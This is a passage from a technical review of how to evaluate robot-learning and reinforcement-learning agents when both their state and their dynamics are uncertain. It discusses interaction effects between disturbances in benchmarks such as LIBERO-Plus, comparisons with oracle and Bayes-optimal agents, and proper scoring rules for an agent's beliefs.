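The 13% of configurations with a reliable excess show that two disturbances can do much more harm than the sum of their separate effects, so adding up a robot's separate losses is not a safe way to certify it. Another 12% had a small positive excess, which Banerjee and Goan do not count as reliable. In the remaining three quarters, the two disturbances together did no more harm than the sum. For this agent, adding the losses would usually have given an accurate or overly pessimistic estimate, but occasionally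 a much too optimistic one.

The 13% figure depends on which disturbances the testers chose and how severe they made them, so it is not an estimate of how often robots in use will meet the problem. Some of the cases near the threshold may also be noise. If each estimate had a standard error of 5% of baseline, about one in six configurations with no true interaction would exceed the threshold by chance. With a standard error of 2.5%, about one in 44 would. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for excesses of 20% or more, which also occurred.

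The rate was about 23% in configurations with delayed actions and 9% in the others. Since the overall rate was 13%, between a quarter and a third of the configurations must have included a delay, which leaves roughly seven to nine cases in each group. The difference is about two standard errors if the configurations are independent, but they share an agent and many of their settings. Banerjee and Goan suggest that a delay breaks the feedback an agent needs to tell an error about its state from an error about its dynamics. Their data are compatible with this, but also with simpler explanations.

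### Pairs of disturbances in LIBERO-Plus

The largest published set of pairs comes from robot manipulation. LIBERO is a collection of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a named item in a basket, and Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, extended it with seven kinds of change:

- the layout of objects
- the camera's viewpoint
- the arm's starting pose
- the wording of the instruction
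- lighting
- background textures
- distortions of the camera image, which they call sensor noise

They generated 14,000 variants of the tasks, removed those that all or nearly all of their reference models solved, and kept 10,030, with between 1,076 and 1,601 for each kind of change. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which a policy trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations attempts each variant once.

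Most of the tested policies are vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output motor commands. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks. On the finished benchmark, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with new backgrounds, 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% with a new starting pose. Fei and colleagues gave it extra training on altered scenes, which raised its success rate with a moved camera to 92.8%. Its success rate with a new starting pose stayed at about 30%, but the extra data had not varied the pose. Newer designs have improved on this. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose.

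All these scores are for one change at a time. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six of the changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair and each single change. They left out changes to the wording of instructions because instructions have little effect on the model, which did about as well with a blank instruction on one group of tasks.

They measure interaction with a covariance. Imagine drawing a successful trial at random from the four cells of a two-by-two design. The covariance, Δ, shows whether finding the first change in that trial makes it more or less likely that the second is there too. In the notation used above, with S for the sum of the four success rates, it is

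Δ = P₁₂/S − [(P₁ + P₁₂)/S] × [(P₂ + P₁₂)/S]

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

Δ = (P₀P₁₂ − P₁P₂)/S²

The covariance is zero exactly when P₁₂ = P₁P₂/P₀, so it also tests whether the two effects multiply. A negative value means that the pair did worse than multiplication predicts, but the pair may or may not have done worse than addition predicts.

Layout and starting pose show how the choice of prediction changes the result. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 71.75% of the time with a changed layout, 39.10% with a changed pose and 24.40% with both. Both predictions also need the success rate without disturbances, which the list of pairs does not include. A rate of 97.1%, with 2,000 trials per cell, reproduces the published test statistic for this pair, 6.13. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, independently measured 96.7% for the same model. With 97.1%, adding the two losses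 predicts 13.8% success, and multiplying the fractions of success retained predicts 28.9%. The observed 24.40% is much better than the additive prediction and clearly worse than the multiplicative one.

| Pair of changes | Success under each alone (%) | Success under both (%) | Addition predicts (%) | Multiplication predicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and image noise | 85.75 and 71.50 | 51.05 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
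| Layout and lighting | 71.75 and 82.10 | 57.20 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| Layout and starting pose | 71.75 and 39.10 | 24.40 | 13.8 | 28.9 |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.30 and 39.10 | 19.05 | −0.7 | 23.1 |

All 15 pairs fall 3 to 13 points below the multiplicative prediction, and eight exceed the additive one. Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", but someone who had chosen the additive prediction could have reported from the same data that most pairs do less harm than expected.

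In their chi-square tests, which check for dependence between two categorical variables, 12 of the 15 pairs are significant at the 0.05 level. Some of these results may be due to chance, since there are 15 tests. Five remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

The test is stricter than necessary, however, because it uses only the successes. It gives the clean cell's 1,942 successes a standard error of 44, the square root of the count, but the standard error for 2,000 trials at 97.1% is only about 7.5. With the correct errors, and assuming the trials are independent, multiplication fails for all 15 pairs, and for 13 after the correction. The shortfall from multiplication is therefore probably real for this model.

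The LIBERO-Plus experiment mostly combines one visual difficulty with another. None of the changes in LIBERO-Plus alters the dynamics. A new starting pose puts the arm somewhere else, but its motors respond to commands as before. The result is therefore not evidence about compound uncertainty as defined here.

### Following the same starting position

Average success rates cannot show which episodes changed, so Sawada and Kasahara repeat the same episodes in every condition. Their LIBERO-CTRL protocol runs 400 combinations of task and starting position under each of six disturbances separately, and then under all six at once with the same settings. One of the six changes the dynamics by making the arm move slightly too far, in slightly the wrong direction or with a lag.

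This design splits the gap between the combined success rate and the product of the six separate success rates into two parts. The first arises when some starting positions are difficult under every disturbance, which makes the share of positions that pass all six separate tests higher than the product. For OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest of three severity levels, that share was 4.6 points higher. The second part is the change when the disturbances act together, which can raise or lower the success rate. Sawada and Kasahara use the term emergent failure for a position that passes every separate test but fails the combined one. A compensated success is a position that fails at least one separate test but passes the combined one.

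At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.5% of cases and compensated successes in 13.75%. The net change was only 0.25 percentage points, although more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed. The interaction can therefore be near zero even when the combination affects many episodes. Under the mildest combination, the model VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the time, and three quarters of those failures were emergent.

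Luck can produce compensated successes even when no disturbance cancels another. Suppose a policy acts partly at random and succeeds 97% of the time whatever the conditions, so the disturbances have no effect. It will pass all six separate tests from 0.97⁶, or 83%, of starting positions. From the other 17%, it will fail at least one separate test but nearly always pass the combined test, so about 16% of starting positions will count as compensated successes.

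Sawada and Kasahara reran the three policies that act partly at random, including VLA-JEPA, and found that the rates of both kinds of change moved by less than 3 points. This shows that the rates are repeatable, but so are those in the invented example. A better control would be to run an identical condition twice and count how many outcomes change. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the partly random policies, so its figures do not have this problem.

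The protocol also cannot show whether the faulty arm movement interacts with the degraded images or whether, for example, the camera interacts with the lighting, because it tests disturbances one at a time and then all six together. Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge that finding which subset is responsible would take further tests.

### How many trials an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to measure than a success rate because it combines the errors of four success rates. A success rate p from n independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The additive interaction is P₁₂ − P₁ − P₂ + P₀, and the variances of its four terms sum to at most 1/n. Its standard error is therefore at most 1/√n, twice the maximum for a single rate.

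| Trials per cell | Largest standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points |

Fifty trials per cell are too few to resolve an interaction of 5 percentage points. With success rates near 50%, a tester needs 1,600 trials per cell for an interaction of that size to be twice its standard error, and about 3,100 for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 level. The tester needs fewer trials when success rates are near 0% or 100%, because outcomes then vary less.

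Experiments on physical robots rarely include this many trials. Xie and colleagues also tested a real robot, which succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar surroundings, 52.8% with new table textures, 80.6% with new distracting objects and 50.0% with both. They describe both together as no harder than the new textures alone. Success with both would be 41.7% if the effects added and 46.4% if they multiplied. With three textures, six tasks and two attempts at each, each condition has about 36 trials and the standard error of the interaction is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with all three yardsticks.

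More trials do not help if they all use the same few tasks. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reran OpenVLA-OFT on the changed layouts of LIBERO-Plus, where the published success rate is 77.1%. The model succeeded 46.2% of the time on 16 tasks (240 episodes) and 66.2% of the time on 64 tasks (960 episodes). With 240 independent trials, the standard error would be only about 3 points, so most of the 31-point gap between the smaller run and the published figure came from which tasks were sampled.

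Sawada and Kasahara allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate uncertainty. Even with 400 matched cases, the 95% interval around OpenVLA-OFT's net change of a quarter of a point runs from −6.0 to +6.5 points. When they reran another model, π0.5, at the middle severity, its net change went from −7 to −3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 2,000 trials per pair in LIBERO-Plus may likewise carry less information than 2,000 independent trials would, depending on how many distinct tasks they cover.

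### Floors and thresholds

Success rates cannot fall below zero, and this floor can hide an interaction. For a moved camera and a new starting pose, adding their separate effects gives a predicted success rate of −0.7%, so OpenVLA-OFT could not have done worse than predicted, however badly the two changes combined. The floor also affects predictions made by multiplication, though less abruptly. One of Sawada and Kasahara's policies, PredVLA, performs so badly when they reword its instructions that it succeeds at most 1.2% of the time under all six disturbances. An interaction could barely lower that rate, and they warn against treating such cases as evidence that combined effects are absent.

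A tester can avoid the floor by choosing milder disturbances, but should also check that the combined task remains possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark with eight test tasks, reports the sharpest drop of any suite discussed here. Five policies succeeded 70% to 99% of the time under each of four disturbances alone, but only 9% to 13% of the time under three combinations of them. Adding or multiplying the separate effects would predict far higher success rates.

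However, the combined scores of all five policies are close to 12.5%, or one task in eight. It looks as though one task remained feasible and the other seven became almost impossible for every policy. If so, the collapse may be due more to the combined scenes than to the policies. Results for each task would show whether this happened. The benchmark compares each combination with the harder disturbance alone, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that a shortfall on that measure does not establish an interaction. Other new suites, including *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), also run combinations.

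Thresholds have the opposite effect and can make two disturbances interact even when each is harmless alone. Suppose a walking robot stays upright as long as its body sways by less than 10 centimetres. A sensor fault adds 6 centimetres of sway, and a heavier torso adds another 6. The robot stays up with either disturbance alone but falls when they occur together. The expected loss is zero whether the separate effects are added or multiplied, but the robot fails completely.

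If each disturbance instead adds 12 centimetres, the robot falls under either one alone and under both together. Adding the two separate losses now gives an expected loss of 200%, so the combination appears to do much less harm than expected. The robot and the mechanism are the same in both cases, so the change in severity alone reversed the sign of the interaction. The Walker2D agent also fell in the combined condition that Banerjee and Goan illustrate, so part of its excess loss may come from crossing a threshold for falling.

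The extra harm doesn't require coupling. If the tester tells the walking robot exactly how heavy its torso is, its belief about the weight is certain, so the coupling is zero. The robot will still fall if its motors are too weak to correct 12 centimetres of sway.

Delay combined with noise is a real example. In a world without randomness, an agent that remembers its recent commands can predict what state it will be in when its next command takes effect, so a constant delay need not reduce performance. Random disturbances make that prediction unreliable. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) tested this in simulated control tasks by adding noise to the agent's actions, and found that performance then fell more noticeably as the delay grew. Each policy had trained on the same delay and noise it faced in the test, so the two can interact even when the agent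 has no unfamiliar dynamics to confuse with an error about its state.

Coupling can also occur without interaction. The distance-only robot is fully coupled after one trial step and still reaches its target, so a two-by-two test would record almost no loss in any cell.

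## Comparison agents that are told the state, the dynamics or both

A two-by-two test can show that two disturbances do more harm together than apart, but not whether the agent failed for lack of information. The Walker2D agent that lost 77% of its performance may have lacked information about its joints and its altered dynamics. Or it may have been unable to walk under those dynamics even with full information, because it had trained only in the ordinary environment. Since either explanation fits the same score, a tester can separate them by running other agents on the same task and telling them some of what the tested agent has to work out for itself.

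### Four levels of information

A comparison agent can be told the state s, the dynamics parameters θ, both or neither. An agent told s receives the true state at every step, and an agent told θ receives the true parameters from the start. V is the highest average score achievable with the given information.

| The agent is told | The problem it faces | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| s and θ | MDP | V(s, θ) |
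| θ only | POMDP | V(θ) |
| s only | Bayes-adaptive MDP | V(s) |
| Neither | Bayes-adaptive POMDP | V(none) |

An agent can ignore what it is told, so extra information never lowers the best possible score. V(s, θ) is therefore at least as high as the other values, and V(none) is no higher than any of the others. Either V(s) or V(θ) can be the higher of the two.

The gap V(s, θ) − V(θ) is the loss from not seeing the state when the dynamics are known. V(s, θ) − V(s) is the loss from not knowing the dynamics when the state is visible, and V(s, θ) − V(none) is the loss from lacking both. These gaps are properties of the task. If the agent under test averages J and gets no extra information, the remaining shortfall, V(none) − J, is due to the agent, which may have learned badly, controlled badly or made poor use of what it observed.

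### Regret that no agent could avoid

Regret is the score an agent loses relative to some comparison agent, and its meaning depends heavily on which one. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an oracle, which knows the true model, from the Bayes-optimal agent, which knows only the probabilities with which models are drawn and does as well as anyone could on that basis. They show that an agent's expected regret against the oracle is the sum of the Bayes-optimal agent's own regret and the agent's regret against the Bayes-optimal agent. In the notation above:

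V(s, θ) − J = [V(s, θ) − V(none)] + [V(none) − J]

Kleine Buening and colleagues work with visible states, but the same arithmetic applies when states are hidden. An agent that is told nothing cannot avoid the first bracketed term, but it can avoid the second.

In Tiger, a standard toy problem, an agent gains 10 points for opening the safe one of two doors and loses 100 for opening the one with a tiger behind it. It can also listen for a noisy clue, but loses one point each time. The rounds repeat, and later points count for less. Lee and colleagues trained a policy that scored 17.9, while SARSOP, a solver that approximates the optimum, scored 19.0. An agent that always knew where the tiger was would never need to listen and would score about 199 under their settings (100 steps with a discount of 0.95).

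The other problem is *Alchemy*, a video game that Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built at DeepMind to compare agents with an ideal observer. The player makes stones more valuable by dipping them into potions. The rules that govern the potions, called the chemistry, change every ten trials, and there are 167,424 possible chemistries. The ideal observer keeps a belief over all of them and searches exhaustively for the actions with the best expected result. Another comparison agent, the oracle, is told the chemistry.

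| Average score | Tiger | Alchemy |
|---|---|---|
| Told the hidden facts | 199 | 288.5 |
| Near-optimal without being told | 19.0 | 284.4 |
| Trained agent | 17.9 | 156.2 |
| Unavoidable regret | 180 | 4.1 |
| Avoidable regret | 1.1 | 128.2 |

The Tiger policy scores 181 points below the oracle, and the Alchemy agent scores 132 below. But the Tiger policy is within about a point of the best expected score possible without the oracle's information, while the Alchemy agent, the better of two that the researchers trained on the full game, beat a script that uses stones and potions at random by only about 10 points. A larger gap to the oracle therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) describes the same problem with oracles in route planning, where an oracle that already knows which edges of a graph are passable gives a regret bound too large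 to be informative.

The Bayes-optimal agent is optimal only on average over the tester's draws. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out that its policy need not be the best one for the true model. In Tiger, an agent that never listens will sometimes beat it, so a tester has to compare averages over many draws and publish the probabilities used to make those draws.

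### Memory improvability

Benchmarks for hidden states already use a comparison of this kind. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state score higher than agents with less, when other factors are roughly equal. An agent with less information could then close the gap by using memory well. If there is no gap, a higher score is not evidence of better memory. The paper's suite, POBAX, contains only memory-improvable environments.

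Tao and colleagues use the game Battleship as an example, in which the player fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the hardest version, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. A "perfect memory" version shows every previous hit and miss, and a third version shows the ships themselves. On the suite's 10 × 10 board the ships cover 14 squares, so an agent that sees them can finish in 14 shots. Even an agent with a complete record of its shots can't match that, because it has to search. Tao and colleagues therefore take their ceiling from a policy that acts optimally on its belief about where the ships are. This ceiling corresponds to V(none) in the table above. A ceiling based on the visible ships would count unavoidable regret against every agent.

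Tests with simulated walking and running bodies commonly hide either the positions or the velocities of the joints. Tao and colleagues compared recurrent agents on these masked inputs with memoryless agents on the full state. More troublingly, the recurrent agents scored higher more often than not, despite having less information, as on Ant and Walker with only positions visible.

Losing information cannot raise the best possible score, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by being easier to train or better at representing a good policy. POBAX includes two of these environments, Walker and HalfCheetah with only velocities visible, and gives the full-state agent a recurrent network too, because the agent performed better with one. It does the same in RockSample, a game about a rover that inspects rocks.

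This makes a score gap an unreliable measure of the effect of missing information. In an invented example, a memoryless agent scores 600 on the full state and a recurrent agent scores 650 on masked inputs, so masking seems to do no harm. But if a recurrent agent would score 800 on the full state, masking actually lowers its score by 150 points, which the comparison with the weaker memoryless agent misses. A mismatch can also make the effect of masking look larger than it is. Tao and colleagues found that network width and the number of parallel simulations also changed scores considerably, so comparison agents have to match in these respects as well.

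Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, offer a repair. They built games in pairs, one fully visible and one partly hidden, with images of the same size so that one network can play both. Their Observability Gap is the score of a memory agent on the visible game minus the score of the same kind of agent on the hidden one. Their Memory Bias is the effect of adding memory on the visible game, where it should not be needed. It follows from these definitions that

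score on the hidden game = memoryless score on the visible game + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

Two of the memory designs had almost the same average score on the hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471, but the averages don't show how the designs differed. The first was better at recovering the hidden state (its Observability Gap was 0.090 smaller) and worse at everything else (its Memory Bias was 0.091 more negative).

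Memory Bias was negative for all seven designs that Wang, He and colleagues tested, but memory helped on the full state in several of Tao and colleagues' environments, so a tester cannot assume the direction of the bias. The Observability Gap depends on the agent's memory as well as the task, since enlarging the memory tended to shrink the gap in two of the games.

### Extending the criterion to the dynamics

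Memory improvability concerns the state. The extension to θ below and the resulting behavioural test for coupling are derived here and are not published results.

A task should count as a test of compound uncertainty only if it is improvable along both axes. Telling the agent s must raise the best possible score either when θ is hidden or when θ is known, and telling it θ must do so either when s is hidden or when s is known. The distance-only robot shows why an improvement in either case should be enough. The table gives its best possible success rates at four tasks when it starts with no idea of its side or its wiring. The robot names its side by sending a message, which does not involve the wheels.

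| Task | Told neither | Told its side | Told its wiring | Told both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name its side before moving | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Name its side after one trial step | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Get closer with its first command | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Get closer with its second command | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle two tasks meet the criterion for both state and dynamics. The first task fails it for dynamics, because knowing the wiring never helps. The last task fails it for both, because the agent has already learned from the trial step which command works.

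In the second task, the right answer depends only on which side of the target the robot is on, yet telling the robot only the wiring closes the whole gap. If it commanded a step to the right and its distance to the target shrank, correct wiring means the robot is on the left. The trial step raised the coupling from zero to one bit and the value of knowing the wiring, θ, from 0 to 50 percentage points.

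A tester can check for coupling between the state s and the dynamics θ without estimating entropy. The tester pauses a run, asks a question whose answer depends only on s, and tells θ to one copy of the agent but not to another. If s and θ are independent in the joint belief, learning θ leaves the belief about s unchanged, so it cannot improve the best answer. A reliable improvement is therefore evidence of coupling. The agent must be able to answer without acting through the unknown dynamics. If it had to drive somewhere to answer, for example, knowing θ could improve its result by helping it drive better.

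The converse does not hold, because coupling can be present without changing the best answer. In the corridor example, after the sensor reads "left", an agent that has to name its position says "left" and is right 56% of the time. If a mechanic tells it that the wheel is loose, it still says "left". If the mechanic tells it that the wheel is sound, the two positions are equally likely and it can say either. Its overall success rate stays at 56%, although the coupling is 0.06 bits.

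Changing the stakes reveals the coupling. Suppose a correct "left" earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and the agent may decline to answer. The uninformed agent then declines, while the informed agent answers when the wheel is loose and earns an average of 0.09 points per episode. A tester should therefore try several stakes before concluding that there is no coupling.

With trained agents, the informed copy needs an extra input, which could change its learning as the recurrent networks did. A third agent that receives a randomly chosen θ during training and testing would control for this, because it has the same inputs but its θ carries no information. With 400 independent episodes per agent, the standard error of the difference in success rate between two agents is at most 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of an interaction is at most 5.

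In the third task, by contrast, neither fact helps by itself, but together they guarantee success. Economists and computer scientists call such facts complements. They call facts substitutes when having one makes the other less valuable, as in the second task. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the simplest cases. Two random bits are complements if the answer depends on whether they match, because each is worthless alone. They are substitutes if two people hold the same bit, because the second person adds nothing. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs a pair of signals that switch from substitutes to complements when the rewards change. The robot's side and wiring similarly change from substitutes in the second task to complements in the third, so a benchmark has to report the pattern for each task separately. Comparing only the agents told both facts and neither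 would miss this difference, because the gap is 50 points in both tasks.

### Agents that are told and still fail

The comparison agents so far have used their information perfectly, but trained agents often don't. Wang, King and colleagues told their Alchemy agent the chemistry. In a simplified version of the game that replaces the images with a list of features, its score rose almost to that of the ideal observer. In the full 3D game, knowing the chemistry helped much less. When they gave the 3D agent the list of features but not the chemistry, it still scored close to the random script, but when they gave it both, it approached the ideal observer.

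This looks like a case of complements, with the features standing for s and the chemistry for θ, although the list of features mainly makes information already in the images easier to use. The researchers conclude that the agent could not connect the chemistry to its own representation of what it saw. In the simplified version, training the agent to count the stones and potions of each kind as a side task also brought it close to the ideal observer, without telling it anything extra during the test. Much of the avoidable regret therefore came from the agent's failure to learn to use what its own actions had revealed about the chemistry.

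Attri's (2026) preprint *ActionShift* applies the comparison to robot manipulation. The benchmark hides the interface between a policy's outputs and the robot's controller, including which output drives which axis, the sign and scale, the frame of reference and the delay. The state is visible, and the simulated arm's physics never change. Under the definition used here, the interface is part of θ because it determines how commands change the state, as in the case of reversed wiring. *ActionShift* therefore tests dynamics uncertainty with s known, although Attri treats the interface as distinct from dynamics.

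Attri trained policies to handle cubes, froze them, and added adapters that try to work out the interface. For picking up a cube, the success rates formed a ladder:

| What the adapter has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.000 |
| The general form that interfaces can take | 0.458 |
| A list of nine candidate interfaces | 0.987 |
| The true interface | 1.000 |

The policy that scores 0 assumes the standard interface and acts on that assumption, so its failure reflects the loss from being confidently wrong. The full distance from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't measure the loss from not knowing the interface. With the list of nine, an adapter that had to identify the interface came within about a point of one that was told. The list accounts for most of the improvement from 0.458, since an adapter that had it and took no exploratory actions still reached 0.929. In terms of regret, a better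 prior made almost all of the loss avoidable.

The best-informed comparison agent can be as unreliable a reference as the least-informed one. When Attri added a delay of two to four steps, the policy that was told the true interface picked up the cube only 2.7% of the time and never stacked cubes, because it had trained without delays and could not plan through them. Attri then trained a new policy that sees its last four commands. This policy picked up the cube 52.8% of the time when told the interface and 36.0% when it had to infer it. Comparing the two scores shows that about 17 points of the shortfall at 36% come from missing information, while the other 47 remain even when the policy is told everything.

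In one delayed cube-pushing task, an adapter that had to infer the interface scored 21.5%, while the one that was told it scored 15.3%. The order reversed when the arm had to pull the cube, and Attri attributes the first result to a quirk of the pushing task. As with the recurrent walkers, an agent with less information can outperform a better-informed one that is not optimal.

### Where the optimum can be computed

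A tester can compute exact values for small problems, such as the distance-only robot, by listing every combination of state and dynamics and every useful sequence of actions. Exact values are also available when the best policy is obvious. In one POBAX maze, for example, the agent has to remember one signal until it reaches a junction, and a short formula gives the optimal score. Somewhat larger problems need approximations. SARSOP approximates the values for Tiger, and Alchemy's ideal observer plans only to the end of the current trial because planning over all ten trials would be intractable. Wang, King and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that one trial usually eliminates most of the possible chemistries.

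For walking robots and robot arms, nobody can compute V(none), so testers rely on trained agents at every level of information. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) vary physical properties in simulated control tasks and train a specialist for each setting as a stand-in for the optimum. They note that this introduces error because a specialist may score below the optimum and because testers can train specialists for only a limited sample of settings. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole of varying length, the specialists beat a single general agent by at least 30 points, and the general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes.

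Benjamins and colleagues also tried telling a general agent the setting. This helped a simulated walker moving through fluids of varying viscosity, especially when they told it only the viscosity and not the properties that stayed constant. It made no meaningful difference to the average score on Pendulum, where the task is to swing up a pole, although specialists had beaten the uninformed general agent there too. Either the agent failed to use the information, or the specialists did better because each had only one pole length to learn. Equal scores for told and untold agents therefore do not show that the information has no value.

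Apart from sampling error, any agent's average score is a lower bound on the best possible score at its level of information. It is also a lower bound at every higher level, because a better-informed agent could ignore the extra facts and act the same way. A tester can therefore train several designs at each level and raise each level's estimate to the highest score achieved with the same information or less. For pushing with a delay, this raises the fully informed estimate from 15.3% to at least 21.5%. The adjustment removes impossible negative gaps between levels, but each remaining gap is a difference between two lower bounds and can still be too large or too small.

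## Measuring what the agent believes

When an agent fails, its score doesn't show whether it held the wrong belief or acted badly on a sound one. In a simulator the tester knows the true state and dynamics, so Banerjee and Goan propose measuring how far the agent's belief b(s, θ) diverges from them throughout a run. They call this divergence the Epistemic Gap and intend it to show when an agent is confused, not merely that it failed. Their main text gives no formula for the divergence, although the choice of formula matters a great deal.

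### Honest doubt and lucky confidence

An obvious candidate is log loss, −log₂ b(s\*, θ\*), where s\* and θ\* are the true values. It is zero if the agent gives the truth a probability of 1, and it grows by one bit each time that probability halves.

Suppose the distance-only robot is closer to the target after its trial step. Two explanations are then equally likely: the robot is left of the target and wired correctly, or it is right of the target and wired in reverse. An agent that assigns each a probability of one half has a loss of one bit in every episode. An agent that assigns a probability of 99% to the first explanation has a loss of 0.01 bits when that explanation is true and 6.64 bits when it is false. In half of all episodes, the Epistemic Gap would rank the overconfident agent far ahead of the one that reasoned correctly.

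Averaging over episodes corrects this. The overconfident agent's expected loss is 3.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for the undecided agent, and ten independent episodes are enough to rank them correctly 99% of the time.

However, averaging only helps if the score is proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting its actual belief. Log loss and the quadratic score are both strictly proper. The quadratic score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so it stays finite even when an agent gives the truth a probability of zero.

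Some natural measures of distance from the truth are improper, such as the total probability that the agent gives to false explanations. If the evidence supports one explanation at 60%, an agent that reports 60% has an expected distance of 0.48, while an agent that claims certainty in that explanation has an expected distance of only 0.40. The average distance between the positions an agent considers possible and its true position has the same flaw. A benchmark that used either measure would reward overconfidence, however many episodes it ran.

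Calibration alone is too weak a check. Gneiting and Raftery define calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are. An agent that ignores the trial step and keeps assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations of side and wiring is perfectly calibrated, because each combination occurs in a quarter of episodes. But its log loss is 2 bits, twice the 1 bit it could achieve by using the evidence from the trial step.

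### Comparing the belief with the ideal posterior

A tester can remove the element of luck altogether by comparing the agent's belief b with the ideal posterior p, the belief that Bayes' rule gives for the same observations and actions. For any given history,

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖b)

H(p) measures the uncertainty that remains after the evidence is taken into account. KL(p‖b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/b), which is zero only when the agent's belief b matches the ideal belief p. After the robot's trial step, H(p) is 1 bit. The divergence is 0 for the undecided agent, 1 bit for the agent that ignored the step and 2.33 bits for the overconfident one. These values don't depend on which explanation is true.

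This also makes agents easier to compare. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations, and agents that choose their own actions end up in different ones. In the parcel task, a robot that drives off to find the wall ends up certain of its side and wiring, while a robot that stays near the target still has one bit of uncertainty. If both reason perfectly, both have a divergence of zero and differ only in H(p), which is lower for the robot that gathered more information. A benchmark should therefore report the two terms separately.

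The tester can calculate p exactly for small problems. Because the tester knows the model, they can approximate p in larger simulators with a particle filter, which represents the belief by a large set of samples. But p also depends on the starting probabilities. If an agent trained only with sound wheels, part of its divergence arises because it had no information about how often wheels come loose.

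Testers may want to rescale the average loss so that a reference forecast scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so testers should publish the raw averages too.

### Scoring the state and the dynamics together

It would be simpler to score the belief about s and the belief about θ separately, but this misses errors in how the agent connects them. Three beliefs that the distance-only robot might hold after its distance has shrunk give identical separate scores:

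| Belief after the trial step | Loss on side (bits) | Loss on wiring (bits) | Joint loss (bits) | Next command is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left and correct" or "right and reversed" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All four combinations equally likely | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| "Left and reversed" or "right and correct" | 1 | 1 | Infinite | 0% |

All three agents are undecided about both their side and their wiring, so only the joint loss distinguishes them. The first knows which command will bring it closer, the second has to guess, and the third always drives the wrong way.

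If an agent has the right belief about s and the right belief about θ but treats s and θ as independent, its divergence from the ideal posterior is exactly the coupling I(s; θ). This coupling is 1 bit here but only 0.06 bits in the corridor example, where scoring the two beliefs separately would do little harm.

The same problem arises in research on prediction. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two agents that both assign heads a probability of 2/3 on any single toss. One treats each toss as an independent draw from a biased coin, while the other assumes that the coin always lands the same way. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that an agent can minimize its log loss on single predictions and still make decisions no better than random guesses, while minimizing the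 joint log loss avoids this. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), agents using trained networks were statistically tied on single predictions but differed significantly on joint ones. These papers concern several outcomes of one process rather than a state and its dynamics, but the same arithmetic applies.

The energy score is a common joint score for continuous quantities. It is proper but only weakly sensitive to errors in the dependence between those quantities, according to *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). The variogram score targets dependence directly, and log loss works if the agent's belief has a density that the tester can evaluate.

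### Decoding a belief from activations

Most trained policies don't output a belief that a tester could score. A recurrent policy updates a list of activations, called its hidden state, at each step, and any belief it holds is encoded in them. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a network that splits its memory into an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, but the recurrence itself doesn't tie the two parts to a physical quantity such as a robot's position.

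In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether ordinary recurrent networks learn to track beliefs without being explicitly trained to. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action. They knew the model of each task, so they could calculate the true belief or approximate it with a particle filter. They then used a separate network to estimate the mutual information between the recurrent network's hidden state and that belief.

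In a memory maze like the one in POBAX, the belief under the best policy contains 6.67 bits of information. The best networks' hidden states captured about 6.5 of those bits, and no network that captured less than 5 bits reached the maximum score.

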